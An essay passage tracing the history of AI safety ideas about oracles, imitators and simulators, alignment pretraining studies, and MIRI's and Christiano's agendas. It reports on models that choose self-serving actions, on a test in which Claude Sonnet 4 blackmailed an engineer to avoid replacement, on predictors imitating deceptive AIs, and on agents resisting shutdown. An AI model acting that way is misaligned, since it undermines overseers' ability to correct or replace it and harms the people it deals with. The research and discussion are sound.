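Further training also makes the models worse imitators. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares how much probability base models and their further-trained versions give to what people did in behavioural experiments. The base model did better in almost every pair, though the average effect sizes were small, at 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. In the Qwen family, the gap widened with each generation because the base models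 became more human-like and further training removed more of that likeness.

Arguments that an advanced imitator is safe because people are fairly safe apply best to base models, which most users never interact with.

### Agent, oracle, tool or imitator?

In the 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer Janus compared GPT models with the older categories and concluded that none fit.

Janus accepted that GPT can act like an agent. If a story needs a smuggler to plan a border crossing, the model can plan the crossing. But it can just as easily write the customs officer who catches the smuggler, so the smuggler's goal isn't the model's. An agent that cared about predicting text would try to make text more predictable and avoid being shut down. Pretraining doesn't reward either behavior, because it never scores the model on what happens after people read its output.

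An oracle is designed to give correct answers, while GPT is trained to give realistic ones, which are wrong whenever the writer it imitates would have been wrong. Each word GPT produces is also added to the text it continues, so its answers become part of the next question. Janus thought people who saw GPT as an oracle would overlook how much it could do by working through a problem at length.

Janus rejected "tool" because nobody had optimised GPT for a particular use, and "genie" because following instructions is only one of many patterns it has learned. "Imitator" came closest, but Christiano's imitators copy one person, whereas GPT can continue situations nobody has written about, with characters who never existed. Janus therefore called the model a simulator and the characters simulacra. A simulator can produce characters with any goal and any level of skill up to the limit of its own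 ability.

The essay also argued that a predictor can outperform everyone it learned from. Its main example was the Decision Transformer, which supposedly played games extremely well after learning from random play. A researcher who had run such tests replied that it performed only 4% as well with random data as with expert data. That example fails, but a model trained on the writing of both chemists and lawyers may still know more than any one of them.

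Readers disagreed about the central claim partly because it has two meanings. The first is that generating text with GPT is a simulation in the sense that the text so far is a state and the model supplies the rule for the next state. This is close to true by definition. The second is that the model predicts text by internally simulating the people and places behind the text, which can only be settled by studying trained networks.

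Yudkowsky objected to both "imitator" and "simulator". In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, published in April 2023, he argued that predicting people can take more intelligence than being a person. One of his examples uses products of two large primes, which people around MIRI had already discussed in their work on human imitators. Someone who posts a list of such products, each followed by its primes, only has to multiply, but a model has to factorise each product to predict the primes that follow.

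Predicting text can be harder than writing it even when no mathematics is involved. A model predicting the results section of a scientific paper has to predict findings that the scientists themselves may not have been able to predict. People spend hours writing a passage that the model has to predict one word at a time. An actor who can guess exactly which mistakes someone will make need not be prone to them.

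Yudkowsky concluded that GPTs are trained on a harder task than being human, and that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do. Several readers accepted his main point but not this conclusion. The task of being human also has no fixed upper limit on performance, since nobody predicts their own sense data perfectly or achieves all their goals. Comparing the two tasks requires specifying how well each must be done, and predicting text moderately well may be easier than living a human life. In the discussion, Yudkowsky endorsed the narrower reading that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level.

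The narrower claim undermines an objection to imitation that was common in 2015, that a copy of a person can't become more capable than the person. We can't infer from it how capable a real network will become, and we can't infer what the network is like inside from its training task. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that people are predictors of their next sense data in the same sense that an AI is a next-token predictor.

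### Steering a predictor by its prompt

The older texts contain parts of what Janus described. Legg's passive oracle could report the probability of one event given another, and Christiano's programmer could get a wiser overseer by describing one in a query. Yudkowsky worried in 2008 that a predictor asked about an unfriendly AI might end up running one. But none of the seven proposals combined these ideas into a single model that takes on whichever character its prompt suggests.

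*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how people could use such a model safely. It compares the process that collects the model's training text to a camera pointed at the world. In this comparison, a prompt is something the camera has seen, and the model infers what kind of world would contain it.

It is hard to prompt a predictive model for the truth. A version of GPT-3.5 wrote that there is no single solution when given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". When the same heading appeared on what was presented as a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. The new prompt changed the kind of document the model was predicting, but the outputs did not show whether the model had any further information about the problem.

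Hubinger and colleagues mainly propose having the model predict useful work by people. For example, a user might show it a researcher starting a project and ask for the result a year later. This is close to the best entries in Armstrong's 2019 contest, which asked an oracle what a person would have written after working for a long time. The proposal also relies on the same assumption as counterfactual oracles, that the model makes each prediction as accurate as possible and doesn't choose an early answer to make later ones easier.

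"Conditioning Predictive Models" also describes a version of the self-fulfilling prediction. A language model usually continues text that it has partly written itself. If it concludes that it is predicting its own output, any continuation is correct, because its prediction becomes the output. The paper argues that developers would have to solve this problem anyway, since such a model would be useless. It raises more concern about a model that considers how its predictions will affect the world. Johannes Treutlein, a coauthor, also worked on the proof that a forecaster's best-scoring announcement is rarely one that comes true.

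The danger they considered most serious has no close counterpart in Armstrong's designs. As AI systems write more of the world's text, a predictor should assign a higher probability to an impressive document having come from one. Similarly, an exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played by people in 1990, but almost certainly by a machine in 2022.

Suppose a model assigns a 20% chance to people solving some problem within a year, and a 0.05% chance to a deceptive AI publishing something that looks like a solution. If a prompt presents the solution as published, the probability that the AI wrote it is about 0.25%. For a much harder problem, which people have only a 0.1% chance of solving, that probability rises to a third. Asking for more impressive work therefore makes the model more likely to predict what a deceptive AI would write.

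The model doesn't have to be superintelligent for this to matter, because even a rough imitation of a manipulative AI could do harm. Hubinger and colleagues noted that predicting the future is fairly safe if dangerous AIs are unlikely to exist in it, but that people then have less need of the model's help. They therefore recommended prompts that make the model predict people working in a world without advanced AI.

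Their argument depends on the model still being a predictor. They thought this was plausible for the models of 2023 but were unsure whether it held for models trained with RLHF. Developers now use far more reinforcement learning than they did in 2023.

### Training text about AI

None of the seven proposals mentions that a machine might learn how to behave from writing about AI. The web text used to train language models includes stories about murderous robots and technical papers about deceptive AI, and a model may draw on them when a prompt describes it as an AI. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026), Alex Turner described this possibility in 2025 as self-fulfilling misalignment.

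Tice and colleagues tested it by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They left the text as it was for one model and filtered out most discussion of AI for another. For two more, they added millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well. They then told each model that it was an AI and had it choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations. One choice was whether to make a successor loyal to the developers' goals or the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

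| Training text | Situations covered by the synthetic documents | Situations drawn from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would score 50%, so the first and third models may have been more undecided than inclined to misbehave. The good documents had a much clearer effect. This effect can't come only from memorising the right choices, because it was just as strong for the textbook situations, which the documents did not cover.

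Further training reduced the differences but did not remove them. When Tice and colleagues instructed the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Oddly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs now did better than the one trained on ordinary text.

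Choosing between two written options is a weak test of how a model behaves, and OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, suggests that the effect may not extend much beyond it. OpenAI trained copies of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents, either good or bad, before reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. On the multiple-choice questions, the copies differed in the expected direction but by less. In conversations, both copies behaved similarly and did at least as well as a copy trained on neither kind of document. On agentic tasks, the average scores did not differ significantly.

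Anthropic got a larger effect with different documents. Kutasov and colleagues had noticed that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a test scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. They suspected that the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and reverted to how AIs usually behave in stories. They wrote new material, including documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and fiction in which an AI acts well and explains its thinking. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, training on this material cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Few of the stories resembled the test, and the improvement persisted after reinforcement learning.

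The two companies' results don't necessarily conflict. Both sets of documents gave reasons for what the AIs in them did, but Anthropic's also described the particular character the model would later play. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. Neither company tested these differences separately, so it isn't clear which of them mattered.

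Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, studied when such text should appear in pretraining. To about 10% of the training documents, they added short first-person reflections in the voice of the character they wanted the assistant to become. One model saw the reflections throughout pretraining and another only near the end. Both resisted attempts to trick them into harmful answers better than ordinary models did, but only the model that saw the reflections throughout made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Its advantage over the other model on those dilemmas was about 4 percentage points at a small model size and 19 at a larger one. The benefits shrank if later training did not connect the assistant to the same character.

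Tice and colleagues found that documents added in the last tenth of pretraining provided most of the benefit. Their documents were closer to their test questions, which may explain why adding them late was enough. The largest model in Minder and colleagues' study had 3 billion parameters, so the trend towards a greater benefit from early training is based on only two fairly small model sizes.

*Alignment pretraining could backfire* also speculates that a capable model might notice that somebody fabricated these synthetic stories to influence it, and develop a character that distrusts its makers. It might notice because language models are good at recognising who wrote a text, and no other document mentions the events in the stories.

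## Why the ideas stayed marginal

Three lists of open problems that AI safety researchers published between 2014 and 2016 show fairly well how much attention the seven proposals received. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out MIRI's main research agenda. Taylor and colleagues (2016) wrote MIRI's second agenda, which focused on machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described problems that researchers could already study in existing systems.

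### The research agendas

Soares and Fallenstein chose six topics, all of them about agents. They asked how an agent can model a world that contains it, how it should make decisions, and how it can reason about logical facts it hasn't had time to work out. They also asked how it can trust a more intelligent successor, how to make it accept correction, and how it can learn what people value. Oracles, tools and imitators were not on the list. They treated prediction as a first step towards a theory of agents, starting with Solomonoff's problem of predicting the next bit of data and then moving on to AIXI because an intelligent machine also has to act.

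They knew some of the alternative work and used the parts that applied to agents. They refer readers to the 2012 oracle paper on the problem of giving an agent a reason to have little impact on the world. They also mention Armstrong's utility indifference, the forerunner of his counterfactual oracle, as a partial solution for agents that resist being switched off.

Christiano thought MIRI's level of interest in decision theory and logical reasoning made sense only if the first very capable AI would keep its way of making decisions forever. He intended his own designs to avoid that outcome.

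Soares and Fallenstein also wanted problems that ordinary AI research would leave unsolved. This may have helped keep imitation off the list, since Abbeel and Ng had published their method ten years earlier and researchers had already used it to fly helicopters.

By 2016 MIRI was giving these ideas more attention. Three of the eight topics in its machine learning agenda concern ideas from the seven proposals: human imitation, mild optimisation (which includes quantilizers) and "informed oversight", which means judging a system's actions well enough to train it. Taylor and colleagues discussed approval-directed agents under the last topic, using the example of a program that writes novels. The program might get away with plagiarism even if it were much less intelligent than its human judge, because it is easier to reword a book than to notice that someone has done so. Christiano had suggested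 that the program should also produce a report to help the judge, such as a list of the books it had borrowed from. Taylor and colleagues did not know what form the report should take if the program might cheat in ways nobody had thought of.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, lists five problems and illustrates them with an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase, cover a mess instead of cleaning it up, put a wet mop in an electrical socket, or meet conditions in a factory that it never met in the office. The problem closest to the older proposals is "scalable oversight", which is how to train a system when people can check only a little of what it does. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask the owner about every object. Christiano, a co-author, had written about occasional human checks for the same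 reason. None of the five problems is specifically about oracles or imitators, and the example throughout is a machine that acts in the world.

### People, citations and money

Very few people developed these ideas. Christiano was responsible for three of the seven lines of thought, and Armstrong wrote or co-wrote the main papers on two others. At MIRI, Taylor did much of the work on imitators and quantilizers. Tool AI seems to have had no researchers. Karnofsky said in 2013 that he had raised it as a possibility that deserved more discussion, not as the right way to build AI.

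But the whole field was small, so a topic with one or two people working on it was not unusually neglected. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015. Soares, who ran it, estimated that $3–4 million a year would pay for nine core researchers, plus supporting researchers and other staff.

Citation counts don't show that oracle research was especially neglected either. As of May 2026, Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed 64 citations of the 2012 oracle paper. The research site SciSpace shows 70 for Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2017), the book-chapter version of MIRI's 2014 agenda. The comparison is rough, because the two databases count differently and the oracle paper came out five years before the chapter, but it suggests that academics gave MIRI's main agenda about as little attention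 as they gave oracles.

The grants also do not show that donors favoured work on agents over the alternatives. The Future of Life Institute, which ran a round of grants in 2015, funded Christiano's blog. A programme officer at Open Philanthropy reviewed the first applications with help from Amodei. With $6 million available, the institute would have had to reject a number of promising proposals, so Open Philanthropy planned to contribute as well.

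Open Philanthropy then examined MIRI in unusual detail. MIRI submitted five of its best recent results, four about reasoning under logical uncertainty and one about systems that reason about systems like themselves. The reviewers included four technical advisers (Christiano, Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah), seven professors of computer science and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. In its 2016 assessment, Open Philanthropy compared the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 instead.

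The advisers strongly agreed that the agent agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, which now looks like the relevant scenario. But the assessment did little to support work on imitation, because MIRI had barely started on its machine learning agenda and the reviewers did not examine it closely. Open Philanthropy thought the newer work might turn out better, though it doubted that MIRI had much advantage in it.

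MIRI (2016) said the $500,000 was its largest grant so far and would support both agendas. A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year. The money was for general support, so MIRI could choose how to divide it.

Oracles, tools and imitation as a route to advanced AI remained marginal, but Christiano's own approach, learning from human approval, had support. He advised Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI in 2017, and that same year was first author of the paper that led to RLHF. The approach had moved from a personal blog to a leading laboratory in less than three years.

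### An oracle would take too long

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a machine needs goals to answer hard questions. Open Philanthropy's transcript of an October 2013 conversation shows what this meant for MIRI's priorities. Steinhardt described a machine that would understand English as well as people do, turn a question into a precise logical and probabilistic form, and answer it using a large database. He thought that Amodei found such a machine plausible. He suggested that Yudkowsky believed anything that understood English that well would need a lot of further reasoning, which would make it pursue goals.

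Yudkowsky surprised Amodei by replying that people might be able to build an oracle without goals, but that it would take about 50 years longer than a "friendly AI", MIRI's term for an advanced AI that reliably does what is good for people. He expected people and AI systems to build advanced AI together, and he didn't see how a system without goals could help with its own design, so he thought the programmers would have to understand all the necessary algorithms themselves. Steinhardt and Amodei pointed out that compilers and proof assistants already help programmers. Amodei also suggested that many such tools together might make up for the lack of an AI that designs itself.

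Yudkowsky, MIRI's leading researcher, rejected goal-free oracles because he thought someone would build an agent long before anyone finished an oracle, not because he considered them impossible or even unsafe. This explanation for the field's priorities has some of the clearest evidence, because he gave it himself when asked.

Yudkowsky's forecast of 50 years of extra theory has not held up well. Developers trained networks to understand English without knowing what algorithms the networks would learn, so they never needed that theory. It is less clear whether the resulting networks are goal-free. Yudkowsky meant a system in which no part chooses between paths by their consequences, and a network trained only to predict text may well make such choices internally.

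He also thought a machine's starting point might not matter. He said a machine that ends up filling the world with paperclips could begin as "a big soup of heuristics" and later turn itself into an agent with something like beliefs and a utility function. Steinhardt and Amodei disagreed, but anyone who accepts his view has little reason to study the early heuristics, since they will eventually have to deal with the agent.

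### Building a safe machine or forecasting an unsafe one

MIRI wanted to know how to build a safe AI, and Muehlhauser's remarks in 2013 suggest that its agenda was not a prediction that advanced AI would have a utility function. He guessed that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He said that people who thought about safety from the beginning would build something very different, much as engineers design autopilot software differently from ordinary programs. An accurate forecast of language models might therefore have changed MIRI's agenda less than one would expect.

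After a long argument about how an AI could learn human values, Karnofsky pointed out how much the discussion depended on agents. He said everyone had been talking as if people would one day give an AI a utility function and tell it to maximise it. He doubted they would ever be in that position, at least without a great deal of testing first. Steinhardt agreed that the discussion presumed an agent of this kind, and said he had mostly tried to choose topics that didn't depend on that presumption.

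The assumption also affected what counted as a solution. Yudkowsky's sample problem was to design an agent that modifies itself but keeps its shutdown button and doesn't stop people from pressing it. Steinhardt suggested a program that regularly reads an input and halts if the input is 1. Yudkowsky found this uninteresting because it describes the machine a mind runs on, not the mind itself. He argued that an intelligent agent would build itself a new machine without the button. He wanted people to face "the central difficulty, as opposed to cleverly dodging it". When Steinhardt objected that the problem presupposed a lot about what AI would look like, Yudkowsky answered that these were mainstream assumptions.

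His objection is right about the agent he described, but an oracle that only predicts, or an imitator, is meant to avoid the difficulty by not being that kind of agent. The shutdown button became one of the toy problems in MIRI's 2014 agenda. If a research programme is about making a goal-directed agent accept shutdown, a design that removes the goal seems off topic.

Yudkowsky was also quick to look for fatal flaws. He complained that people proposed designs for friendly AI without attacking them the way computer security experts would. His examples included Karnofsky's tool and Christiano's idea of asking what a person would conclude after a hundred years of thought in a room. Steinhardt replied that Christiano had never offered this as a finished solution, and Amodei added that Karnofsky had published his idea so that others could criticise it. When Steinhardt said that Yudkowsky wanted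 a concrete plan for keeping people involved in an AI's decisions, Yudkowsky agreed and said he could then point out how it would kill them. Looking for fatal flaws is a good way to test a design that somebody is about to build, but it is less useful for deciding which rough ideas deserve a few years of work.

### Learning about people by predicting them

The 2013 conversation came close to an idea that later became important. Steinhardt argued that an AI would form concepts for everything people care about, because it would need them to predict what people do, but that these concepts would have no connection to its actions.

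Yudkowsky expected prediction to produce the wrong concepts. A machine that predicts what people agree to would learn one large category that includes every way of fooling them. His example was loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would need to know about this bias to manipulate people. But it would have no reason to work out what they would want without the bias, which is among the first questions the designer of a friendly AI would ask.

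The argument is fairly convincing for a machine that studies people as obstacles, but less so for one that learns from their writing. People have written at length about loss aversion, including what someone without it would choose, and a model has to learn something about this to predict those texts. The same is true of the difference between persuading someone and tricking them.

Nobody in the conversation considered a machine trained only to predict what people write. The predictor they discussed was always part of an agent with some other goal. They did talk about learning from demonstrations. Steinhardt described programs that infer from a person's driving how much the driver dislikes bumpy or slippery roads. Yudkowsky asked whether people had labelled the types of road in advance. They had, and he said he would have been very impressed if the program had formed the concept of slipperiness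 by itself. He expected commercial systems to stay well below human levels of abstraction, so he didn't think ordinary progress would supply the concepts he needed.

### Imitation looked too weak and too hard

One common explanation for why imitation in particular stayed marginal is that a copy of a person seemed unable to surpass the person. Christiano reported this view at the time in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, but disagreed with it. The 2016 agenda gives this explanation some indirect support. Taylor and colleagues wanted methods that would still work on systems far more capable than any in existence, and they cited Christiano's warning that otherwise a gap would open between what AI could do safely and what it could do efficiently. He and his critics therefore agreed that imitation had to go beyond human level to be useful, but disagreed about whether it could.

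Christiano thought the main problem was that learning to imitate someone is often harder than achieving the same goal in another way. Taylor and colleagues had the same concern about copying an engineer. The evidence for this explanation is better, because it comes from people explaining their own doubts. But these people worked on imitation, so their doubts explain why they treated it as an unsolved problem and do little to explain why everyone else left it alone. Christiano also wasn't very worried, because he thought machine learning researchers were already dealing with the difficulty and that it would not become radically worse as AI improved.

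### Atari, Go and the trend towards autonomy

In 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned to play dozens of Atari video games, and in 2016 its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. Both used reinforcement learning. Taylor and colleagues mentioned such results as signs of rapid progress. Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed the growing promise of reinforcement learning first among the trends making accidents a more pressing subject. When Karnofsky reviewed his opinions in September 2016, he cited reinforcement learning as a reason for losing faith in tool AI.

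These successes influenced people in 2016, but they came too late to explain the earlier focus on agents. Yudkowsky argued against oracles in 2008. Soares and Fallenstein, writing in 2014, took their concept of an agent from decision theory and Hutter's mathematics. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had lost to other methods, and Steinhardt corrected him, saying they were "the hottest thing around". It seems that MIRI arrived at agents through theory, and that Atari and Go later made agents look realistic to many more people.

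AlphaGo could equally have drawn attention to imitation, since it had started by predicting human moves.

Gwern argued in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools, and Tallinn had pointed out in 2011 how easily someone could turn a tool into an agent. Amodei and colleagues had a related but simpler reason to concentrate on agents, which was that AI systems were becoming more autonomous. They wrote that a speech recogniser or another system that only makes recommendations can usually do limited harm, while a machine that controls an industrial process may do damage that people can't correct in time. This was a sensible way to choose problems for a paper about accidents, whether or not tools would succeed. But as a result, safety researchers gave the least attention to the systems that looked safest.

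### Predictors that nobody had to train

The older proposals often assumed that a very good predictor would be available, which may help explain why they stayed obscure. Some work did address training, however. Taylor and colleagues compared several methods for training a system to answer questions as a particular person would.

Much of the earlier work deliberately set training aside. Yudkowsky said in 2013 that he wanted to know what a solution would look like with infinite computing power before anyone tried to approximate it. Steinhardt passed on a research question he had heard from Christiano about an AI with unlimited computing resources and a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. The question is how the AI could find out which utility function it is supposed to acquire.

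Soares and Fallenstein defended this approach with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the next move doesn't follow necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer could search the whole tree, but the description gave programmers the concepts they needed to build practical chess programs. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to do the same for general intelligence, and thought that in this case the theory had to come first because mistakes could kill people.

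Assuming unlimited computing power makes prediction look like a solved problem, because Solomonoff induction then predicts about as well as anything can. The interesting questions about language models only arise when computing power is limited, such as what a network of a given size will learn from a given collection of text. The texts show that people idealised the predictor and why, but it is a judgement made in hindsight that this kept the proposals from being taken up.

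Another plausible explanation is that text prediction was weak, though this has the least direct evidence. Before GPT-2, no text predictor had shown broad ability. At a 2013 meeting, Steinhardt mentioned programs that learn shortcuts and autocomplete suggestions from what a person types, but said they could not yet infer the person's goals or tactics. Yudkowsky imagined a program that detects someone renaming every variable called Fred to George and offers to finish the job. Neither connected autocomplete with the question-answering machine they discussed later in the meeting.

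People seldom write down why they are not considering something, so the lack of stated reasons proves little. Mahoney's argument that text prediction requires general intelligence had been available since 1999, which suggests that the field lacked a convincing demonstration more than it lacked the idea. But few safety researchers may have read him.

### Christiano's account in 2019

Christiano discussed his disagreement with MIRI in August 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He said that MIRI researchers had not really engaged with even the clearest explanation of his approach from two years earlier. He partly blamed himself for not explaining it better, and added that they had no obligation to respond.

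Christiano thought his critics had become less pessimistic over the previous four years about choosing a suitable training objective, the main problem his work addressed. They still believed that amplification only moved the core difficulty somewhere else. Christiano did not accept that they had shown such a difficulty existed. He asked whether they believed this because many plausible solutions had failed, and he thought hardly anyone had yet proposed a serious candidate.

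MIRI and Christiano also wanted different things from a safe AI. MIRI researchers liked the example of an AI that can copy a strawberry without doing serious harm. Christiano thought they were more willing than he was to settle for a system that does one thing, partly because they considered the whole problem harder. He wanted safe systems that could compete with unsafe ones in general. By his account, MIRI thought it was probably impossible to make AI safe with anything like existing techniques, so an imitator built by ordinary machine learning had little to offer them.

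Christiano was a party to this dispute and said he didn't understand other people's views very well, but his account fits what Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had said in 2013. It also suggests that the two sides had trouble understanding each other even when they tried. Christiano said that very few machine learning researchers agreed with MIRI or understood where its views came from, and that most people who made an effort ended up understanding only one side.
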